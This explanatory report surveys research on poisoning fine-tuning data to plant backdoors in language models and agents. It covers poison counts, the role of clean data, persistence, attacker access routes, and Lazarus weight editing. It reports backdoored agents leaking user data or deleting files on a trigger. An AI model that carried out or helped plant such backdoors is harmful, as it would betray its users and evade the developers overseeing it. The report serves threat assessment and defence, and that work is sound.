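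The order of the data also matters. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were scattered at random through the dataset. Placing them at the very beginning mostly failed, because training on the later clean examples gradually removed the backdoor. Placing them at the very end worked if there were at least 100, but not if the learning rate fell towards zero during training. Developers commonly shuffle their data, so an attacker who knows nothing about the order is likely to get the most favourable one.

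Some training settings can defeat an attack. Clarke and colleagues found that a backdoor in Gemma never appeared when they replaced AdamW, a standard method for updating the weights, with plain stochastic gradient descent. Most of their experiments trained a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power. When they trained all the weights instead, the backdoor usually appeared and then vanished as training continued. An attacker would often guess the common settings correctly, but couldn't be sure of the result.

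A higher learning rate hurts the attacker when the backdoor is already in the starting model. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) studied weight poisoning, in which an attacker publishes a poisoned model that a victim then downloads and fine-tunes on clean data. The model was BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify text. A backdoor that made negative film reviews count as positive worked 100% of the time under the usual settings, but only 65% of the time when the victim raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005. A higher rate gives the victim's data more influence, which helps an attacker who has poisoned that data but overwrites more of a backdoor already in the weights.

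### Full data or similar data

Kurita and colleagues also compared two assumptions about the attacker's access to the victim's data. In the full-data setting, the attacker has the victim's entire fine-tuning dataset. In the similar-data setting, the attacker has only a dataset from another source for the same kind of task, such as product reviews when the victim uses film reviews. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer for the simplest and most elaborate attacks they tested. The ranges cover different substitute datasets.

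| Victim's task | Simple attack, full data | Simple attack, similar data | Elaborate attack, full data | Elaborate attack, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging reviews | 100% | 14.5–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detecting toxic posts | 99.2% | 74.2–79.5% | 100% | 96.7–100% |
| Detecting spam | 97.1% | 97.3% | 57.8% | 60.5% |

The elaborate attack worked nearly as well with a similar dataset as with the real one. Knowing the real data mainly helped the attacker conceal the attack. An unpoisoned spam filter scored 99.0 out of 100 on ordinary emails. The simple attack reduced this to 41.0, which any victim would notice. The elaborate attack reduced it only to 98.8 when the attacker had the real data, but to 68.8 when the attacker had similar data.

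Kurita and colleagues use the full-data setting partly because they think defenders shouldn't rely on secrecy. They cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. They also point out that many fine-tuning datasets are public, or come from public sources that an attacker can copy. Their results also suggest that hiding the exact dataset does little good, since an attacker can use a similar one. In the example of the firm's assistant, most of the examples are public anyway, and the contractors know roughly what the rest look like. Secrecy would still make a careful attack somewhat harder. However, Kurita and colleagues tested small models on narrow tasks, and their attacker controlled the weights, so the results may not carry over to someone who adds examples to a modern assistant's data.

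### A backdoor that needs clean data

That attacker's poison is mixed with clean data from the rest of the dataset. The attacker may need to know what the clean data contains, because Clarke and colleagues found that its content can determine whether a backdoor forms at all. The amount of clean data may be less important to know, since Souly and colleagues found that it hardly changes how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

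In their main experiment on harmful behaviour, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on sets of 970 examples. In the poisoned examples, an assistant cheated on small tasks by satisfying the grading rule while neglecting the task itself, and an instruction told it to do so. Developers sometimes add such an instruction, a method called inoculation prompting, in the hope that the model will cheat only when told to. Here the instruction also served as the trigger. The clean examples used the model's answers from before fine-tuning to other tasks in the same collection, with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant.

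The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models open-ended questions, and another language model judged whether the answers were misaligned, meaning that they showed harmful attitudes or intentions. With the trigger instruction, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The rate was 6.7% after training on poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% after training on a mix of 20% poisoned and 80% clean examples. The training sets were the same size, so the model with the higher rate was trained on only 194 poisoned examples, compared with 970 for the other.

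With the ordinary instruction, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, so a normal safety test would probably have missed the change. With an instruction that resembled the trigger but didn't mention cheating, it gave them 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. Clarke and colleagues ran each mixture three times and reported the worst point of each run, so the rates may overstate what a developer would find at the end of training.

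The effect was much larger in an experiment with a harmless behavior. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a student on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the student never answered in German. They then trained another student on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users. This student answered in German 72% of the time when a message mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on only the original 5,000 lists produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time.

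The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues also trained models on 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with a name that has been out of use since the nineteenth century. Afterwards, at most 10% of the models' answers to Michael's general questions sounded nineteenth-century. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised the share to 72% in Qwen and 77% in Gemma. A small image classifier behaved similarly.

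The clean data has to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean answers in the cheating experiment with a general collection of instructions, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 15.7% to 9.7%. When they used school mathematics problems instead, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone. Replacing all the clean lists of numbers with general instructions eliminated the German backdoor, but replacing half of them only weakened it.

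This may also explain why Souly and colleagues saw so little effect from clean data. In their Llama experiments, each poisoned example showed the model answering a harmful question when the trigger was present. For each of these, they included an example of the model refusing a harmful question without the trigger, so the training data contained this contrast whatever else they added. Their poisoned examples also showed the planted behaviour openly, which probably made it easier to learn.

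### Why contrast can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model that predicts the trait, such as answering in German, from two features of an example: the task and the trigger. These always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the data can't show which of them the trait belongs to. The regression also includes a penalty that keeps the student close to its original behaviour. The task makes up much more of each example than the trigger, a single name, so the student can fit the data with a smaller change by linking the trait to the task. The trait then doesn't appear in replies to ordinary chat messages, which don't contain the task. Clean examples, which have the task but not the trait, rule out this link and leave the trigger as the better predictor.

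The regression gives a formula for how much of the trait appears when a chat message contains the trigger:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c ÷ P + c ÷ (a + q × C))

L is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows, P is the number of poisoned examples, and C is the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. The constant a measures how strongly the penalty discourages a link with the task, and the much larger constant c measures how strongly it discourages a link with the trigger.

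Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Without clean data, more poison can't raise L above a ÷ (a + c), which is also about 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L never exceeds about 6%, however much clean data the developer adds.

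The 76% is close to the 72% in the German experiment, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence for the formula. The formula reproduces the general pattern, including the failure of both all-clean and all-poisoned datasets. It can't explain why Gemma learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data, or why the method for updating the weights matters so much. The researchers treat it as a simplified hypothesis.

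Clarke and colleagues stress in their accompanying post, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), that they showed the effect in small models and on datasets they built themselves. They tested two language models, almost always by training a small set of added weights, and most experiments used the same name as the trigger. They haven't tested pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. The German and bird-name experiments also used more training steps as the clean data grew, and the researchers checked whether this caused the effect only in the most diluted case. The cheating experiment doesn't have this problem, because every run had the same number of steps.

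### Harder to plan or harder to notice?

An attacker who depends on other people's data can't fully predict the result. The same poisoned examples may do nothing in one dataset and create a backdoor in another, so a trial run of fine-tuning on the poisoned examples alone would be misleading. Poisoning too much of the data can also remove the backdoor. In a set of 30,000 lists, the German backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were.

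Avoiding these failures seems to require little knowledge, though. The attacker has to expect the dataset to contain many clean examples of the same kind, as it normally does when many people contribute to one task, but doesn't have to know any particular one. The firm's contractor can assume that colleagues are answering similar customer questions, and the outsider can read the public dataset.

The effect on detection is probably more important. If the firm trained a test model on the contractor's examples alone, it might find almost nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding everyone else's examples. Clean data can also hide behaviour that would otherwise be obvious. In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, examples of risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every prompt. When the researchers added a trigger to those examples and mixed in general instruction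 data, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

The attacker can't remove every clue, because the trigger must set the poisoned examples apart from the clean ones. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the examples, the German backdoor disappeared in all nine settings they tried. A firm that compares its sources might notice such a feature, though a name is easy to overlook. Overall, the dependence on clean data looks like more of a problem for the defender than for the attacker. This judgement is tentative because Clarke and colleagues chose both the poison and the clean data, so their experiments didn't include an attacker who had to guess.

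### The training that follows

He and colleagues argue that the many stages of training make it hard for an attacker to control the effect of poisoned data. The attacker typically has access to only one stage and knows neither the data nor the methods of the next. Poison from supervised fine-tuning may fade during preference training, and customers may then fine-tune the model again. Even good examples in a prompt can counteract some attacks. He and colleagues conclude that the threat from poisoned supervised examples is much smaller by the time the developer releases the model. Their position paper relies on other researchers' experiments.

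An approximation that Kurita and colleagues use shows why later data matters. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired output. The backdoor has a loss of its own, which is low when the backdoor works. After one small step of clean training,

change in backdoor loss ≈ −learning rate × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

Each gradient is a list of numbers that shows how changing the weights would change a loss. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is negative, clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor, but if it is positive, clean training can strengthen the backdoor. The attacker can't calculate the sum without knowing something about the later data.

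Several experiments support He and colleagues. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German, then trained it to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and with at least 100 the attack success rate was below 30%. However, that training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor will do this only by luck or because safety training already covers the behaviour.

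Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then gave the models supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The attack that did not survive was meant to make the model obey harmful requests, which safety training works against. The three that survived made the model produce gibberish, repeat private instructions from its prompt, or favour a particular product or false claim. The first attack may also have failed because the models, which had at most 7 billion weights, were not capable enough to learn the harmful behaviour properly.

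The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) were harder to remove, and the study did much to raise concern about persistence. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to have two kinds of backdoor, and both persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Supervised training was the most effective countermeasure, particularly in smaller models. Zhang and colleagues object that the backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and doubt that a real attacker could do this between pretraining and safety training. The study is therefore better evidence that a strong backdoor can persist than that an outsider could plant one.

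*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who releases a poisoned model and knows nothing about what users will train it on. Ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning, while a backdoor designed to conflict less with clean training kept more than 99%.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested software-engineering agents. Their attacker knew the developer's intended type of task and which software would connect the model to its tools, but had no access to the developer's data. The developer first fine-tuned the model on successful examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving programming tasks. The table gives attack success rates for an ordinary backdoor,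 which worked 100% of the time before this training, and for one the attacker had strengthened before release.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

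Supervised fine-tuning did nearly all of the weakening of the backdoors, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each rate comes from 100 tests, so differences of one or two points mean little. Later training weakens an ordinary backdoor, as He and colleagues say, but doesn't reliably remove it, and an attacker with general knowledge of the task can make it last longer. After Zhan and colleagues added the ordinary backdoor to the largest model, the share of a standard set of programming tasks that it solved fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer could notice by comparing the model with a clean copy.

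The attackers in both studies controlled the weights before release and could keep training until the backdoor was robust. None of the firm's three attackers can do this. They don't need to if the firm fine-tunes its assistant once before deploying it, because no later training will weaken the backdoor. If the firm retrains the same model every month on new examples, a backdoor from one contractor's work may fade within a few updates unless the contractor keeps adding to it.

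## What access does the attacker need?

In the studies where backdoors best survived later training, the attacker controlled the model's weights. Most people in a position to poison a firm's fine-tuning data have far less access. They may be able to write a few hundred examples or only vote on replies, and someone else decides whether their work enters the dataset.

He and colleagues complain that studies of poisoning often assume access to the data without explaining how an attacker would get it. Developers of large models, such as Meta with its Llama series, supervise the people who write and annotate their instruction and preference data, then clean the results. Firms that fine-tune a model for one task usually collect a small dataset themselves, which is easier to check. The objection is fair for studies that simply place poison in the data, but it is less convincing for the firm in the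 running example, which takes three-quarters of its examples from a public dataset.

The table shows the routes to that firm's assistant. It assumes that ten contractors share the 4,000 commissioned examples equally.

| Route | Attacker in the example | Access needed | What the attacker can influence | Who reviews it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Outsider | A place among the contributors | Their own share of 15,000 examples | The dataset's maintainers, then the firm | Experiments |
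| Commissioned examples | Contractor | The job | 400 examples (2% of all the data) | The firm, and any agency that supplies the contractors | Experiments |
| User feedback | User | An account with the assistant | Their own prompts and votes among 1,000 | Mainly automatic filters, if the firm has any | Experiments with simulated votes |
| Insider or stolen account | Anyone with a suitable login | Permission to change the stored data | Up to all 20,000 examples | Whoever monitors changes to the files | Real account thefts, but to spread malware |
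| Fine-tuning service | The firm itself, if it were malicious | A customer account | The whole dataset | The service provider | Experiments on commercial services |
| Altered starting model | The publisher of the open-weight model | Control of the model before release | Every weight the firm starts from | Nobody, unless the firm or a hosting site audits the model | Experiments |

### Public datasets and the open web

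Contributing to a public dataset can require very little access. People contributed to WildChat, one source of the Olmo prompts, by using a chatbot. Such contributors write the prompts but not the replies, so they have less room to insert poison than contributors to a dataset that accepts complete examples.

An attacker can also publish a whole dataset and so control every example in it. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) describes an attacker who poses as a data provider and waits for a developer to train on the data. If the outsider in the running example had published the public dataset instead of contributing to it, they would control 15,000 examples, or 75% of the firm's data. Their main difficulty would be getting the firm to choose the dataset.

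Boisvert and colleagues tested data poisoning on AI agents trained to handle customer requests and navigate websites. A small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. The attacker had to know what kind of input the agent receives and which actions its software accepts, both of which are usually public. The attacker didn't need the weights or any details of the training run.

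The same study includes an attacker with no access to the dataset. Developers increasingly collect training data for agents by having a capable "teacher" model browse the web and use tools, then train a smaller model on recordings of what it did. Someone who controls a page or tool that the teacher visits can plant instructions there, and the teacher's response becomes part of the recording. The prompt injection becomes fine-tuning poisoning when the smaller model is trained on that recording, and the effect remains in its weights even after the page is gone. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, published by the researchers' company, ServiceNow, explains that the teacher still completes its main task, so the recording counts as valid training data.

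Boisvert and colleagues simulated the attack in both experiments in this part of the study. They had the teacher encounter planted instructions in 200 of 4,000 recordings (5%) on one benchmark and 1,242 of 54,000 (2.3%) on the other. The owner of one ordinary website would probably reach a much smaller share, because the developer chooses which sites the teacher visits. But the owner has one advantage over other data contributors, because a backdoor needs its trigger to appear again once the model is in use, and the owner can keep the trigger on the page for the finished agent to find.

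### Contractors and labellers

A contractor hired to write training data can poison it without any special technical access. A labeller has less control, because they choose the better of two answers but usually write neither. He et al. list three earlier studies of preference training in which the attacker could alter some of the data but had no access to the model, which is roughly the labeller's position.

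People higher up the data supply chain can influence more of the data. A dishonest manager at a vendor of preference data might be able to alter a whole weekly batch, while a labeller can alter only their own judgements. The developer may know the vendor well but know almost nothing about its workers.

This route gets more human review than the others, but supervisors mostly look for careless or unhelpful answers. It is unclear how often they would recognise deliberate sabotage. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned examples into the data themselves, so their experiments did not test whether supervisors would catch them.

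### User feedback

Users need only an account, and for many chatbots anyone can open one. But the developer decides whether to train on their votes and how heavily to weight them. A single user's influence also shrinks as more people vote. In the running example, someone who casts 20 of the 1,000 votes controls 2% of the feedback and 0.1% of all the training data.

A vote is harder to review than a written example because it contains so little information. The reviewer sees a prompt, the model's reply, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People vote for many reasons, so an odd vote is only weak evidence of poisoning.

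The ChatGPT update of April 2025 involved no attacker, and Hillel and colleagues' study used simulated logs, so neither is evidence of a deliberate attack on a live product.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

An insider with permission to edit the stored dataset, or an outsider who steals that insider's login, can add new examples and change other people's. Either attacker may also be able to alter data that reviewers have already approved. Among attackers who work through the data, these have the most power, but they also need the most privileged access.

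It is also the only route with a substantial record of real break-ins. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 an attacker used a contributor's compromised account to push a malicious change to one of Microsoft's public code repositories. The change stole login details from developers who opened the repository in coding tools such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI. GitHub, which hosts the code, responded by disabling 73 Microsoft repositories.

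A similar attack followed on 17 November. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two malicious releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents. The toolkit has about 190,000 downloads a month. The attacker published the second release after the Python Package Index, the site that distributes the toolkit, had quarantined the first, so the attacker evidently still had publishing access. The malware copied many kinds of credentials, including those for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets. If a stolen Hugging Face login belongs to someone who can edit a dataset that other developers train on, the thief could alter that dataset.

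Sometimes an attacker wouldn't have to steal a login. In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had shared a link that gave outsiders control of an entire storage account. Cybernews' *Microsoft AI research team allegedly leaks 38TB of private data* reports that anyone with the link could have deleted or overwritten the files, and that Wiz warned an attacker could have inserted malicious code into every AI model stored there. There is no known attack that used the link.

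None of these incidents is a case of fine-tuning poisoning. The two attacks in 2026 spread malware to steal credentials, which a thief can use or sell immediately. A poisoner has to wait for someone to train a model on the data and deploy it, and then get the trigger into the model's input. That delay may be one reason thieves with suitable access have chosen other crimes.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. In a post on the sabotage of AI systems, Banerjee argues that we never hear about the most successful operations, because victims don't like to admit that their systems were compromised and attackers have no reason to advertise. Backdoors are especially likely to go unreported, because even the victim may not know about them. Still, hidden attacks are only a possibility, and this argument gives no reason to think they are common.

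### Attackers who control the whole training set

People often use the term "fine-tuning poisoning" for two attacks that don't require adding examples to someone else's dataset. In one, a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads a harmful dataset and has the provider train a model on it. In the other, a supplier publishes a model that already contains a backdoor.

He et al. sort earlier studies by the attacker's access to the data and to the model, and their categories fit this distinction well. A data contributor has partial access to the data and a fine-tuning customer has full access to it, but neither has access to the model. A model supplier has full access to both.

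A customer also has a different victim from a contributor, who deceives the developer training on the data. The customer knows what the data contains, so the victim may instead be the provider, whose safety rules the customer is trying to undo, or people who later use the customer's model. Souly and colleagues acted as customers when they planted backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo. Their experiment showed how a commercial model responds to poisoned data, but they didn't have to infiltrate an honest developer's dataset.

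The difficulty rating depends on whether the attacker contributes training data or supplies the model. Gaining control of the training data is a major obstacle for a contributor, but a supplier has it from the start. A CVSS assessor who treated this control as a privilege the supplier had to gain would overrate the difficulty of the supplier's attack. The supplier's main obstacle is persuading somebody to use the model.

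Customers and suppliers can also use as much poison as they like, which affects how studies are designed. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% or 2.3% of the recordings when the attacker worked through web pages and tools, but started from models trained with poison rates of 50% and 25% when the attacker was a supplier. The firm's contractor, who writes 2% of the data, couldn't come close to the supplier's rates.

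Finally, a supplier can test the finished model and retrain it if the backdoor doesn't work, all before anyone else sees it. A customer can usually do the same by submitting another dataset. The contractor may get only one chance and may never have access to the firm's test versions, so a high attack success rate in a study of suppliers is a poor guide to how often a contractor would succeed.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, treats the supply chain as a channel that delivers an attack, and classifies the attack itself by how it works. This distinction is useful because the same backdoor could reach a firm in a contractor's examples or inside a downloaded model. The mechanism would be similar, but the attacker would need different access, so the difficulty would also differ.

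A supplier loses control of the model after releasing it. If the firm then fine-tunes it on clean data, the backdoor may not last. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning erased some ordinary backdoors in agents, weakened others, left others intact and rerouted the rest. ServiceNow reports that the backdoors in its experiments survived even extensive fine-tuning on clean data. The supplier usually can't predict the result, because each user will train the model differently or not at all.

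### Microsoft's research on poisoned coding agents

Coding agents make the supplier's attack more serious because they run commands on the user's computer. Microsoft's security researchers published a warning about these agents on 12 November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs their own commands on someone else's machine.

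*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data of an open-weight model and publishes the result. The attacker chooses all the data and the training method, but has no control over who downloads the published model or which software they run it in.

The researchers used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion weights, that can run on ordinary computers. The poisoned examples were meant to make the agent carry out a harmful command, such as deleting the user's files, when it came across the trigger in a file or file name. The researchers tested this on five code repositories that were not used in training. The average attack success rate was between 33% and 63% when about a sixth of the training examples were poisoned, and between 84% and 95% when about a quarter were.

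A quarter of the data in the running example would be 5,000 examples, more than all ten contractors write combined. A contractor might still be able to backdoor a coding agent, because Syros and colleagues tested only those two shares and did not look for the smallest share that would work. Boisvert and colleagues needed far less poison to backdoor their agents, but they used older models that had not been trained to reason at length before acting.

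Controlling the training method helped the attacker as much as controlling the data. Adding the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary work. The smaller model's score on a test of computer terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1%, a loss that a user might notice. A short course of reinforcement learning on normal tasks then raised its score to 35.6%, higher than before the attack, while the attack success rate stayed at about 96%. The larger model recovered less completely, and its average score on a test of real software repairs hardly improved. Someone who only contributes data could not add this second stage, because they never have the model itself.

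The attack was less reliable in software that the attacker hadn't prepared for. The researchers built their poisoned data with Claude Code, a coding tool from Anthropic, where the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. In OpenAI's Codex, the rates were 37% and 63%. An attacker could prepare for several tools, even commercial ones, since anyone who runs such a tool with their own model can see how it presents information to the model.

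Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents require "greater attack complexity" than chat models, and expect the barrier to fall as open models and coding tools improve. They mean the extra work of training, not the CVSS metric of the same name. Their conclusion also depends on how ambitious the attacker is. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repaired security flaws correctly but, when the code came from the Linux kernel, also added a line that printed a harmless message. The researcher called such a model very simple to create. The model only had to make a single edit, whereas the agents in *Kerkoporta* had to work through long, multi-step tasks.

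### Lazarus, a backdoor without poisoned data

Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, introduced Lazarus, an attack that reprograms dormant neurons without fine-tuning. A neuron is a small unit of the model that performs a calculation with its own set of weights, and a dormant one rarely becomes active. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to give a capable agent a hidden command.

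In one test, Papailiopoulos altered an agent model with 8 billion weights and asked it to repair a web server. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that the agent worked normally for three turns, then downloaded and ran an external program when it encountered the trigger, a common connection error.

To use Lazarus, the attacker needs permission to change the model's weights file and enough computing power to run the model. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) that about 50 example prompts were enough to teach a simple classifier to recognise the trigger inside the model. The attacker didn't add these prompts to a fine-tuning dataset or retrain the model. Lazarus is therefore model poisoning by NIST's definitions, like the older BadEdit method, and its low effort can't be used to judge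 how easy it is to poison a dataset.

The attacks also differ in whose model the attacker can alter. In *Kerkoporta*, the attacker makes a new version of a model and hopes somebody will choose it. With Lazarus, the attacker can tamper with a model the victim has already chosen or even built. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways to get this access. The storage link that Microsoft's researchers exposed in 2023 is a real example of such an opening.

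| | *Kerkoporta* | Lazarus |
|---|---|---|
| Access to training data | Complete control | None |
| Access to the model | Control of the fine-tuning and the published weights | Permission to edit the saved weights |
| Further training | Two stages | None |
| How the model reaches the victim | The victim downloads the attacker's version | The same way, or the attacker alters a model the victim already has |
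| Access after release | None, but the trigger must appear in something the agent reads | None, but the trigger must occur, and can be an ordinary event such as a date |

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the altered weights when asked to look, although reliable detection requires a comparison with the original model. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, said that the research justified preparation but that its framing went further than the evidence. He pointed out that Microsoft had given no detection rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who was trying to avoid it.

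Lazarus may also take less expertise than its description suggests, at least for someone with the right tools. ITPro quotes Microsoft as saying that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 discovered most of the technique autonomously. Such tools are less able to replace the access an attacker needs. None of the firm's three attackers could use Lazarus with their initial access, because none of them can edit the model's weights. The contractor would come closest if the firm gave its contractors accounts on the system where it also keeps the model.

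## How much data, time and money does an attack take?

The contractor in the running example writes 400 of the firm's 20,000 examples. That may be plenty for a backdoor or far too few, depending on whether the poison share or the poison count determines an attack's success. If the share matters, a larger dataset protects the firm because the attacker has to poison more examples. If the count matters, the other 19,600 examples give little protection.

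The best experiments on supervised fine-tuning suggest that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset. In one experiment, fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough to create a simple backdoor, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Researchers have backdoored test models for less than $100 in computing, but they controlled the training themselves. Hardly anyone has measured the cost of getting poisoned examples into somebody else's training data, which is probably the larger expense.

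### Count or share?

Early studies of poisoned fine-tuning often reported only the share of the training data that was poisoned. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), by Alexander Wan and colleagues, gave the number of poisoned examples. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, as few as 100 made T5, an older Google language model, treat a word or phrase of the attacker's choice as negative. None of these early studies tested how an attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, so they couldn't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share.

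Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the number of poisoned examples separately from the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They trained each model for one pass through its dataset, repeated each setting five times, and had GPT-4o judge whether the replies obeyed the harmful requests. The attack success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data.

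One of these models was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It obeyed 96% of the harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. With a similar-looking phrase in place of the trigger, it still refused 93%. The poison did little visible damage to the model's other abilities. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but a model fine-tuned without poison scored only 50%, so the drop seems to have come from fine-tuning in general.

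The pattern was the same for GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. They tested a backdoor that switched the model's answers to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The evidence is weakest for the largest dataset because training on it was expensive, so the researchers ran most of those settings only once.

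The table compares a fixed count of 90 poisoned examples, the top of that range, with the number an attacker would need as the dataset grows if the poisoned share had to stay at 9%.

| Size of dataset | Share made up by 90 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples needed for a 9% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 900 |
| 20,000 (the firm) | 0.45% | 1,800 |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | 9,000 |
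| 2.1 million (Olmo's supervised examples) | 0.004% | 189,000 |

The firm's contractor could carry out the attack alone if it takes 90 examples, which is less than a quarter of the contractor's own work, but not if it takes 1,800, which is more than four contractors write between them. The dataset in the last row is much larger than any Souly and colleagues tested in fine-tuning, so a fixed count is only a guess at that size.

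### A formula for the success rate

Souly and colleagues also had a program search for simple formulas that fit their results. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo it found

attack success rate = (2 ÷ N)^(0.9^P)

where N is the size of the dataset and P is the poison count. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9. As the exponent approaches zero, the whole expression approaches 1, or 100%, whatever the value of N. The size of the dataset therefore matters less and less as the poison count rises.

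According to the formula, an attacker needs about 32 poisoned examples to reach 80% with a dataset of 1,000 examples, and about 37 with a dataset of 100,000. Both numbers are lower than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues give in their text, so the formula is a better guide to how slowly the requirement grows with dataset size than to the requirement itself. They warn that slightly different data, or a different choice of mathematical operations, could have produced another formula.

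It is less clear why the number of poisoned examples matters so much. Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack works only after a certain number of successive training steps that include poison. Each step uses a batch of examples, and in their pretraining experiments, attacks needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. Their hypothesis, which they leave for others to test, would explain why clean data makes so little difference, since adding clean examples doesn't reduce the number of steps that contain poison.

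For the best-known result from the same work, Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Each was about 1,680 tokens long, for a total of 420,000 tokens. A fine-tuning example can be a single question and answer, so writing 250 of them can take less work than writing 250 such documents.

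### What the fixed count leaves open

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset, but it depends strongly on the learning rate and also varies by model. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues couldn't determine why.

The amount of data an attack needs probably also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues studied a narrow set of backdoors: switching language, producing gibberish and obeying requests the model would otherwise refuse. These are simple to learn and easy to measure. The researchers don't know whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in a particular context, requires more data. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor, which the poisoned examples never showed openly, took thousands of examples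 as well as the right kind of clean data.

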